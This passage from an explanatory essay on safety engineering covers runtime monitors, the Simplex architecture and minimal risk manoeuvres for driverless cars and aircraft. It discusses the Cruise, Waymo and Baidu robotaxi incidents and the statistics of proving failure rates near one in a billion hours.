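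Separate programs can also detect errors instead of outvoting them. Knight and Leveson mention two programs that controlled the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could fly and land safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Two programs are enough if the system has a safe way to stop, because it does not have to determine which one is right.

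### The monitor/actuator pair

A program that only checks another program can be much simpler than a second program that does the same job. Koopman and Wagner recommend a shutdown monitor of this kind. Engineers call the arrangement a monitor/actuator pair, in which the "actuator" is the entire channel that does the work, including its computer.

In an electric steering system, the actuator channel reads the sensors, calculates a steering angle and drives the motor. The monitor runs on separate hardware and checks each command against a few limits, such as how far the wheels may turn at the current speed. If a command breaks a limit, the monitor cuts power to the motor. This makes the pair fail-silent, meaning that it produces no output after it detects a fault. The monitor can't replace the bad command because it doesn't generate steering commands itself.

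Suppose the actuator channel issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 such commands. A dangerous command then reaches the wheels once in 10 million hours. But the steering still stops working about once in 10,000 hours, plus whenever the monitor trips when nothing is wrong. Replacing dangerous steering with a loss of steering is a clear gain only if the car can cope without steering.

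A broken monitor is easy to overlook because the car steers just as well without it. If monitors fail once in 100,000 hours and the car tests its monitor every 10 hours, the monitor is broken about 0.005 per cent of the time. If nobody tests it for 10,000 hours, it is broken for an average of about 5 per cent of that time. A monitor designed to miss one dangerous command in 1,000 would then miss about 50 in 1,000.

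The two halves of the pair must also be kept from disabling each other. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to separate a complex driving program from its safety software. The two can run on different computers, on different processor cores in one computer, or in partitions kept apart by a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer's resources. With any of these, a crash in the driving program leaves the safety software running.

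Steering has to be fail-operational at least until the car has stopped, so one pair is not enough. With two pairs, the second takes over when the first falls silent. No voter is needed because a pair that is still delivering commands has passed its own monitor's checks. If the pairs fail independently and each falls silent once in 10,000 hours, both do so in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 5 per cent of these silences share a cause, both pairs fall silent together about once in 200,000 hours.

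Each of Ariane 5's two inertial reference units checked itself and shut down after an error. If two such units are identical, an unusual but harmless manoeuvre that shuts down one will shut down the other too. Designers can avoid this by making the second unit different and much simpler.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, pairs a complex channel with a simple backup. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running.

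The backup in a car does not have to drive well and may only be able to brake in a straight line. The monitor therefore has to hand over control while braking can still prevent harm, which may be well before the complex controller has done anything visibly wrong.

The switching rule for a stationary obstacle takes one line of algebra. Let *v* be the car's speed, *d* its distance from the obstacle, *b* the deceleration that the brakes can achieve, and *t* the longest time that can pass before they take effect. The complex controller could be accelerating during that time, at up to *a*. It may stay in charge as long as

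*d* ≥ *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*)

The first two terms are the distance covered before the brakes take effect, and the last is the braking distance from the higher speed. In the earlier example, a car approaches a stationary lorry at 27.8 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². Suppose the monitor checks the rule every 0.1 seconds, the brakes need 0.2 seconds to build up pressure (so *t* = 0.3), and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s². The right-hand side is then 8.3 + 0.1 + 51.5, or about 60 metres. The attentive driver in that example, who needed 1.5 seconds, had to notice the problem about 90 metres away.

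The rule depends on accurate values. On a wet road with *b* = 4 m/s², the monitor would have to switch 111 metres from the lorry. If it still used the dry-road value and switched at 60 metres, the car could hit the lorry at more than 70 km/h. If it always used the wet-road value, it would often brake unnecessarily.

The complex controller can therefore operate only in states from which engineers can prove the backup can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address this limit for path-following mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. Their system calculates these states during operation, based on current conditions, and can choose among several backups. They report that it kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and also when a controller trained to imitate examples was in charge.

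If another car is moving ahead, the rule must also allow for how sharply that car might brake. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) describes a scheme of this kind in which cars provably never collide if they all follow the rules. Manheim stresses that such proofs are possible only when the system's dynamics are fully known. Otherwise, designers may have to settle for a circuit breaker, a fixed limit that stops the system and requires no model of how it behaves. He considers this much weaker, but it could have helped Knight Capital. If the company's unwanted position grew evenly over the 45 minutes, an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the trading in less than a minute.

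Aviation engineers use the broader term "runtime assurance" for designs that keep an unproven function within safe limits during operation. ASTM International, a technical standards organisation, has issued a practice for it, F3269, which applies to complex functions in aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper on safety filters for an experimental F-16 jet, cites work that describes F3269 as an industry standard. A safety filter is related to Simplex but adjusts a dangerous command instead of handing control to a backup.

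Runtime assurance aims to give a complex controller authority only while the conditions for its safe use continue to hold, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). It does not prove that the controller itself is safe.

### What a monitor achieved in tests

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test a monitor for a learned driving program. The program steers and brakes using cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The monitor uses only the lidar, with a geometric method guaranteed to detect any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. If the driving program misses an obstacle that matters, the monitor brakes.

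The researchers made the program miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its commands from an empty road. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the monitor and stopped in time in all ten with it. The researchers then moved the obstacle to the neighbouring lane, where it was harmless. The unmonitored car finished the route every time, but the car with an older version of the monitor finished only one run in ten because the monitor kept braking for the obstacle.

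The new version also uses the driving program's lane detection to work out which lane an obstacle is in. For obstacles in the next lane, it eases off the accelerator instead of braking hard. The car then finished seven runs in ten without a collision, but took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5.

Letting a monitor use information from the program it checks is risky, and the researchers derive the condition that it must not use anything that feeds into the function it is checking. For example, if the same software cleaned up sensor data for both the driving program and the monitor, and deleted a pedestrian from that data, both would miss the pedestrian. The researchers would let the monitor use lane detection because obstacle detection does not depend on it. This is debatable, since the same learned model produces both from the same sensor data, and glare or dirt might disrupt them together.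 The researchers acknowledge that if both fail, the new monitor can be less safe than the old one.

The case for safety rests more on a proof than on the test runs. Ten successful runs can't rule out a failure rate of 25 per cent, and these ten were nearly identical. The proof assumes that the sensors work, that the safety software operates within its verified limits, and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car. It doesn't cover a child running into the road.

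*Aero-VPA* (2026) tests a drone controller with a monitor, or "shield", that lacks such guarantees. On one type of mission, the drone succeeded in 6 or 7 of 36 attempts without the shield and in 19 or 20 with it, so it still failed almost half the time. A monitor that intervenes often and usually helps is useful, but it is not enough for a system that has no other protection if the monitor fails.

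### Whether a monitor only moves the problem

Critics can object that a monitor faces the same difficulties as the supervisor it replaces. It has to detect the hazard, it may intervene when nothing is wrong, and nobody supervises it.

How well the monitor detects hazards often determines how fast the system may go. Suppose a lidar method reliably detects obstacles taller than 0.2 metres plus 1 per cent of their distance. It can detect a lorry from far away, but it reliably detects a box half a metre high only within 30 metres. By the braking rule above, the car could then travel at no more than about 68 km/h on a dry road. The numbers are invented, but any monitor with a limited detection range imposes a similar speed limit. If designers ignore that limit, the monitor no longer provides the protection they claim for it.

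False alarms can do more harm than missed hazards. The formula for the remaining risk with a supervisor, λ(1 − *r*) + μ, also holds for a monitor. If λ is 10⁻⁵ hazardous failures per hour and the monitor catches 99.9 per cent of them, missed failures cause harm at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the monitor also stops the car needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to a crash, μ is 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times as much. If one needless stop in 100 led to a crash, μ would be 10⁻⁵ per hour and the monitor would make the car no safer.

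Designers are therefore tempted to make a monitor less sensitive or turn it off. Uber had done both before the fatal crash in Tempe, delaying one emergency braking system and disabling the other. On Ariane 5, the self-check raised a false alarm and shut down both units over a number that was no longer needed.

The usual reply to the objection that nobody supervises the monitor is that a chain of monitors checking monitors can end at a part simple enough to verify thoroughly. The braking rule needs only a few quantities and one comparison. Engineers can check the formula by hand and then test its program at the limits of every input, which they can't do for a learned driving program with millions of parameters. A monitor also avoids a problem with human supervisors, who get bored and lose their skills when failures are rare, and it can test its own parts every time the car starts.

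This reply is convincing when the danger can be expressed in a few measurable quantities, such as distance and speed, but much weaker when detecting the danger takes as much understanding as the task itself. A monitor meant to stop the Waymo car in Austin from passing the school bus would have had to recognise a school bus and its signals, which it could not do from lidar distances alone. It would probably have needed its own learned perception, with the same kind of weaknesses as the system it was checking.

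A monitor can also apply its rules correctly and still miss a harm that the rules do not cover. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing runtime filters mainly check local safety, such as whether the next manoeuvre avoids a collision and stays on the road. A vehicle can pass every such check and still use up the energy it needs to finish its journey. Designers can add rules for energy and other hazards they think of, but each new rule complicates a monitor that was trusted because it was simple.

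Bansal, Yu and colleagues note that nobody has yet built a backup that can do everything a driverless car does without essentially copying its full software. Their own safety layer covers specific faults and only has to bring the car to a safe state. Braking may be enough for a car that fails to detect an obstacle on an open road, but an aircraft in flight can't stop where it is, so its backup has to keep flying it until it lands.

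## Reaching a safe state when nobody can take over

The cheapest response to a fault is to hand control to a person. A car's driver can already see, judge the situation and recognise a safe place to stop, at no cost to the manufacturer. If the car gives ten seconds' warning and the driver takes over in that time, the damaged system only has to last those ten seconds. Without a driver, the system has to find a place to stop, get there with whatever still works and stay there until help comes. The manufacturer then has to supply spare sensors, a spare computer and a second way to steer and brake, even though most cars will rarely need them.

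### The minimal risk condition

When an automated road vehicle cannot complete its trip, it usually brings itself to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, instead of handing over control. The driving that gets it there is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists three triggers for the manoeuvre: faults, reaching the limits of the conditions the vehicle was built for, and events that nobody considered.

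Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. Standards also differ on whether such a stop is a safe state. Stolte and colleagues found that a draft of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise without any malfunction, equates a minimal risk condition with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes them. The researchers conclude that a vehicle can reach its minimal risk condition and still pose more risk than is acceptable.

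*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) defines the manoeuvre more strictly, requiring an analysis of the vehicle's surroundings. A vehicle that stops without this analysis may still end up in a minimal risk condition, but so may a vehicle that does anything else. By this standard, a backup that brakes in a straight line performs a minimal risk manoeuvre only if something has first checked that stopping there is acceptable.

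### From the fault to the stop

Suppose a driverless car loses half its braking power on a motorway. It first has to detect the fault, for instance by measuring less deceleration than the applied brake pressure should produce.

The system then has to work out what it can still do. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains why with the example of a pedestrian crossing. To choose a safe approach speed, a vehicle has to know its braking capability and the state of the road. If it gets too close too fast, it can no longer guarantee that it will stop before the crossing, and braking can only reduce the harm. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop. If it can brake only half as hard, it needs 24 metres, and would have to slow to 35 km/h to stop in 12.

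Next, the car has to choose where to stop. The total risk is the risk of crashing on the way plus the risk of being hit after stopping. If a car stopped in a motorway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of being hit, and help takes 30 minutes, stopping there carries a risk of about 3 per cent. If the next exit is three minutes away and the damaged car has a 1 in 2,000 chance per minute of crashing, driving there carries a risk of 0.15 per cent. On a slow city street, the risk of being hit might be only 1 in 100,000 per minute. The same 30-minute wait would then carry a risk of 0.03 per cent, so stopping at once would be safer than driving on for three minutes.

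These numbers are invented, but *Automated vehicles* makes the same comparison. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe, so there is a strong reason to move the car to the shoulder or back into traffic. In towns and on rural roads, other traffic is slower, so staying stopped is less dangerous.

The software that makes this choice may be the part that has failed. Stolte and colleagues describe a remedy from a German research project, called Safe Halt. While the normal driving software is working, it keeps planning an emergency path, with a speed limit for each part, so that the car already has a place to stop if the software fails. A separate system then follows the path and uses its own obstacle detection to slow down or stop early. This system can change the car's speed but not its path. If another car has since broken down on the hard shoulder, Safe Halt can avoid hitting it but may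 leave its own car partly in the lane. Stolte and colleagues also assume that the end of the path is a safe state, and say that proving this needs further research.

Once the car has stopped, it has to stay stopped and call for help. It needs a parking brake that works without the failed part, power for its lights and radio, and a rule against driving off by itself. If help is slow, the battery can run out, leaving the car stopped but unable to make way for an ambulance. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, reports that some Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic drained their batteries and needed towing.

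### How long the system has to keep working

A driverless metro train can usually stop safely where it is. Lille in France has run such trains since 1983. Metro brakes typically need power or air pressure to stay released, so they apply when the supply fails, and the signals keep the next train off the occupied track. A stopped car has no such protection from the traffic behind it. The main exception for trains is a fire in a tunnel, when the train should continue to the next station, which may take two minutes, so that people can get out.

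A car on a motorway may need half a minute to reach the hard shoulder. A spacecraft landing on Mars takes about seven minutes to descend through the atmosphere to the ground, and cannot pause on the way. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed in 2021, its radio signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth, so it was on the ground before its controllers could know the descent had begun.

A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine over an ocean may have to fly for hours on the other one. A nuclear reactor takes longest to reach a safe state. Its chain reaction stops within seconds of shutdown, but radioactive decay keeps producing heat, about 7 per cent of full power at first and about half a per cent after a day. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a per cent is about 15 megawatts, and without cooling the core can melt.

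These times determine how many spare channels a system needs. Suppose that each channel left after the first fault fails at a rate of λ per hour and that the system needs *T* hours to reach a safe state. The chance that one channel fails before then is about λ*T*, and the chance that *n* independent channels all do is about (λ*T*)ⁿ. With λ = 10⁻⁴ and a maximum acceptable chance of 10⁻⁵, one remaining channel is enough if the system can reach a safe state within six minutes, and a slower system needs more channels.

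| System | Where it is safe | Time needed | Chance that one remaining channel fails first | Channels needed after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a motorway | Hard shoulder | 30 seconds | 0.8 in a million | 1 |
| Burning metro train in a tunnel | Next station | 2 minutes | 3 in a million | 1 |
| Spacecraft landing on Mars | Ground | 7 minutes | 12 in a million | 2 |
| Airliner over an ocean | Runway | 3 hours | 300 in a million | 2 |
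| Reactor after shutdown | Cooled for 30 days | 30 days | 70,000 in a million | 5 |

The table uses one failure rate throughout so that only the time varies. It ignores repairs, which staff can make at a reactor but not on a spacecraft. It also leaves out common-cause failures, which have more time to occur during a long wait. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly after an earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled nearly all the backup generators at once, and three cores melted.

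Designers can also reduce the need for working parts instead of adding more. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours by gravity, evaporation and natural circulation, without pumps or operators. Frequent places to stop along a road have a similar effect for a car. If the only safe place is an exit ten minutes away, the car in the table needs two remaining channels instead of one.

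### An aircraft that lands itself

Some light aircraft can already land themselves if the pilot becomes incapacitated. They use Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport based on runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, announces its plans over the radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

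Garmin says its Autoland system was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on December 20, 2025. A Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. The operator said the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were still able to fly, but left Autoland engaged because of the mountains, cloud, ice and unexplained loss of pressure.

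The landing succeeded, but it is limited evidence because one landing cannot establish a failure rate, the pilots could have taken over at any time, and the aircraft was still fit to fly. Autoland deals mainly with the loss of the human pilot, whereas a driverless car has to reach a safe state after part of the car itself has failed.

Autoland also got the situation partly wrong, telling controllers in an automated voice that the pilot was incapacitated when both pilots were conscious. The error did no harm because landing at the nearest suitable airport was sensible either way. But a car on a city street often has no response that is right in every situation it might be in.

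### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. By Koopman's timeline, the Cruise car struck her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. One-twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

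The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software chose between pulling over and staying put based on the type of collision, and it misclassified this one as a side impact. Pulling over might have been a good response to a scrape with another car, but it was a terrible one with a person underneath. McDermid and colleagues make the general point that hazards depend on the setting. Their example is a humanoid robot, which may be physically the same in a retirement home and a factory but poses different hazards in each.

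The car had some of the information it needed. Koopman, drawing on two reports commissioned by Cruise, writes that the car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian just before impact. But a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. When a wheel began to spin because her body resisted the car's motion, the software detected a problem with the vehicle and slowed it to a stop. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

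The investigators found no failure of hardware or software in the narrow sense. The car could steer, brake and follow its plan, but it had misidentified its surroundings. A collision makes such mistakes more likely, since it can block or damage sensors and put people and objects in places the software does not predict. A system without human override therefore has to assess its situation correctly after a collision, when it is least able to.

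Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car where it was. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet would have one to ten such collisions over 100 million miles.

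California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, amid a dispute over whether the company had told regulators about the dragging. Cruise took all its driverless cars out of service two days later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Koopman recommends that after any collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves. He suspects that Cruise's designers were in a hurry to clear the road because earlier robotaxis had been criticized for blocking traffic. The recommendation is sensible for one car that has hit something, but it depends on somebody being free to answer, and two years later in the same city, sometimes nobody was.

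### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

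A backlog like this can appear suddenly. If staff can answer ten requests a minute and only eight arrive, waits stay short. If 15 arrive, five more cars are left waiting every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last to arrive will wait ten minutes. Stopped cars also slow the traffic around them, which can lead to more requests.

In its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled during San Francisco's December power outage. That figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) puts the company's whole Bay Area fleet at just over 800 cars, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. In at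 least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park. Waymo says it did so while officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes Mayor Daniel Lurie as saying he had called Waymo's chief executive about blocked emergency vehicles and asked for the cars to leave the road immediately.

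Waymo has since given its cars more information about power failures so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It told the hearing that it had also given its emergency hotline dispatchers more training and now sorts problems by urgency. These changes address the bottleneck, but it is hard to judge whether they are enough because Waymo would not tell the supervisors how many remote operators it had for its fleet or when it would have more.

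The two San Francisco cases seem to require opposite defaults. The Cruise car should have stayed still, and many of the Waymo cars should have kept moving. Designers can reconcile the two by making the default depend on whether the car has hit something. After hitting something it cannot identify, a car should stay put until a person has looked, because moving may cause irreversible injury. A car that has hit nothing and is only uncertain about a traffic light can usually proceed with caution. This rule still depends on the car detecting that it has hit something, and a car that rightly stays put can block an ambulance.

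### When a whole fleet stops

Engineers usually assess the minimal risk condition for one vehicle at a time. Suppose that each of 800 cars is stuck on the road 0.1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that ten or more are stuck at any moment is then about one in 70 million. In practice the cars share software, remote staff and a data network, so a common-cause failure can stop many of them at once, and that figure no longer applies. One stopped car may be a nuisance, but a hundred can close a city's main roads, so the safety of each stop depends on how many other cars are stopping.

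On the evening of March 31, 2026, around 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the streets of Wuhan. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that local police considered a system fault the likely cause and that Baidu had not commented. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says without giving a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" and made them stop where they were. If so, each car's safety mechanism worked as intended, but so many cars stopping at once created a hazard.

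According to the article, several drivers rear-ended the stopped cars. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and neither the emergency button nor the back-seat telephone brought effective help. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, and Baidu's service in Wuhan closed. San Vicente reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) that permits resumed in July. Earlier that month, most of the Wuhan cars were still under covers in remote car parks.

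A fleet operator can limit the size of such an event by installing new software on a few cars first, splitting the fleet between independent data centres, and keeping enough remote staff to handle well above average demand. A draft Chinese national standard from June 2026 would also require a car to use its own systems to handle the loss of its connection or of remote assistance. That would remove one shared dependency, but the cars would still run the same software, so a situation the software mishandles could stop all of them at once.

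## How much evidence a system without override needs

The most direct evidence that a system is safe is a long period of use without a dangerous failure. The length of that period depends on the failure rate allowed, and removing the supervisor lowers the rate allowed for the system itself. Suppose a regulator accepts one catastrophic computer failure per billion hours of driving, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a supervisor recovers from 99 per cent of the car's failures and never intervenes wrongly, the car itself can fail at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Without the supervisor, the car itself must meet the 10⁻⁹ limit. A fleet of 1,000 cars could demonstrate 10⁻⁷ in a few years of continuous driving, but would need more than three centuries to demonstrate 10⁻⁹.

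### Where 10⁻⁹ comes from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from aviation, where it limits how often any one failure condition may prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely. The European guidance document *AMJ25.1309 Change15* explains the reasoning. Problems with aircraft systems accounted for about 10 per cent of serious accidents, or roughly one per 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), and new designs were to do no worse. But nobody could check a design against this total until every system on the aircraft had been analysed. The document therefore assumes "arbitrarily" that an aircraft has about 100 such failure conditions. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ each.

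In a slightly different account, the International Federation of Airworthiness puts the past rate of accidents caused by systems at four per 10 million hours, which makes 10⁻⁷ per hour a fourfold improvement. Both accounts assume 100 failure conditions. An aircraft with 1,000 of them, each exactly at the limit, would have ten times as many accidents as intended.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect on September 26, 2024, dates the US safety criteria for aircraft systems to 1970. It also requires manufacturers to limit the chance that two failures combine into a catastrophe when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. A broken monitor that nobody tests is one such hidden failure.

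The FAA's accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), exempts some evacuation equipment from numerical requirements because evacuations have too many possible causes for anyone to determine their probability. The agency instead accepts particular design features or specific reliability tests. As Congress instructed, the guidance also has manufacturers document certain failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. Boeing's assumptions about pilot response times were too optimistic for the 737 MAX.

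Koopman and Wagner reach the same figure for cars with a different calculation. They imagine a fleet of a million cars, each driven for one hour a day, with a safety goal of one catastrophic computer failure every 1,000 days. Because a fleet this large drives a million hours a day, it can have only one such failure per billion hours.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). If it has just done so, the rate could still be high and the system lucky, so engineers ask which rates would make such luck implausible. With the usual limit of 5 per cent, the highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

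e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so λ*T* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/*T*

According to the rule of three, if a system runs for *T* hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most 3/*T* per hour. A system with a higher rate would fail in at least 95 per cent of such tests.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 units running continuously |
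|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 3 × 10⁵ | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 3 × 10⁷ | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 × 10⁹ | 340 years |

One failure during the test raises the bound from 3/*T* to about 4.7/*T*, so the required test time rises from 340 years to 540. The rule also assumes that the test conditions match real use, that the failure rate stays constant, and that the testers notice every failure.

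A supervisor makes the task easier by splitting one untestable claim into two that can be tested. Showing that the car fails at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour takes 3 × 10⁷ hours of driving without a failure. The rule of three also applies to single events, so 300 successful recoveries in a row would show that the supervisor misses at most about one failure in 100. Multiplying the two bounds gives 10⁻⁹ per hour.

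The multiplication is valid only if the 300 recoveries are representative of the failures that actually occur, and simulator trials cannot guarantee that. The case for the supervised system is therefore weaker than the arithmetic suggests, although both parts of it can be measured.

### Why faster testing does not close the gap

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they note that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

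Developers fix each fault they find, and the program improves. Reliability growth models extrapolate this improvement to predict how often the corrected program will fail. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program from an earlier experiment, whose chance of failing on a given input had fallen from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. A flight control program that processes ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the developers would reach that level after removing 23 faults. But each remaining fault causes failures more rarely than the one before, so finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

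Testing faster than real time helps with some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, could reach the target in 1.3 years of testing. A reactor's emergency shutdown system also acts only when needed, so testers can simulate many emergencies in a row. Steering and flight control systems process inputs continuously, so testers have far less idle time to skip.

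Computers have become much faster since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible, but argued that other doubts then matter more. The simulator may misrepresent the world, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong may make mistakes. If a simulator never produced a person trapped under the car, a trillion simulated hours would not have revealed how Cruise's software would respond to one.

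Testers can also save time by testing only difficult situations, assuming that a car that copes with them will also cope with easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, checked this assumption on eight openly available driving programs, and most did not satisfy it. The researchers also could not assume that a program that completed a manoeuvre from its starting point would complete it when started partway through. They concluded that current methods cannot give strong enough guarantees. They did not test the commercial software in today's robotaxis, but any company that relies on selected scenarios has to show that its own software passes this check.

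### What a failure-free run predicts

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that a test does not rule out. A regulator may instead want to know how likely the system is to keep working. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the best-known answer. With no useful prior knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for *t* hours without a failure has about a 50% chance of running another *t* hours without one.

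The calculation is short. Treat every possible rate as equally plausible at the start. After *t* failure-free hours, high rates have become less plausible in proportion to e^(−λ*t*). Averaging the chance of surviving a further *s* hours over all rates, weighted in this way, gives

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* = *t*, this probability is one half. Rushby applies the result to airliners in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*. Manufacturers can test for about 10⁵ hours, while all the aircraft of one type may fly about 10⁹ hours over their lifetimes. By the formula, a test with no failures gives only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the fleet will complete those hours without a catastrophic failure.

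Yet airliners do much better than this. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the 2022 fatality risk on commercial jets as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person flying every day would have a fatal accident about once in 25,000 years. Those aircraft had pilots, and engineers had examined the requirements, designs and code before the first test flight. The question is how much that examination should count as evidence of safety.

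### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines beliefs held before a test with the test's results. Its usual weakness here is the starting belief, since an engineer who starts out very confident in a system will end up very confident too. In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only one or two beliefs that can be defended and assumes the least favourable possibility for everything else.

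In Rushby's version, which he credits to researchers at City University in London, the belief is a probability *p* that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If it does contain one, it fails with some unknown probability *q* in each hour. The chance of surviving *n* hours is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first stays the same, because software without a fault does not develop one with use. If a thorough examination of the design justifies *p* = 0.9, the chance of a failure-free lifetime is at least 90 per cent, however long that lifetime is.

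That is still not enough for an industry, because among ten aircraft types approved in this way, one would probably have a dangerous fault. Regulators therefore also need evidence from operation. The least favourable *q* is low enough for a faulty system to have survived so far but high enough for it to fail soon. Even with that *q*, a system with *p* = 0.9 and *t* failure-free hours has a 97 per cent chance of surviving another *t* hours and a 93 per cent chance of surviving another 9*t*. With *p* = 0.5, the chance of surviving another *t* hours would be 83 per cent, still well above the even odds that follow from ignorance.

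Rushby points out that a fleet enters service gradually, so an aircraft type can begin its 10⁹ hours of flight without first accumulating the 10⁸ hours of experience that the method seems to require. Flight tests only have to support the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, that experience supports the next six months with more aircraft. If each stage multiplies the total hours by ten, four stages lead from 10⁵ to 10⁹ hours.

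All of this depends on *p*, which is hard to justify. An engineer could estimate it from how often software developed by the same methods later turned out to have dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone had collected such records. Nobody had counted, for example, how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Experts also could not agree on what failure rate to claim for software built according to IEC 61508, a widely used general standard for safety-related electronics.

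Expert confidence in a failure rate is a poor substitute. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who makes a claim about how likely a system is to fail when called on, and who also states a confidence in that claim. Suppose the claim is at most *y*, and the expert has a doubt of *x* that it is true. If the claim is wrong, the system might in the worst case fail every time. The chance of failure could then be as high as

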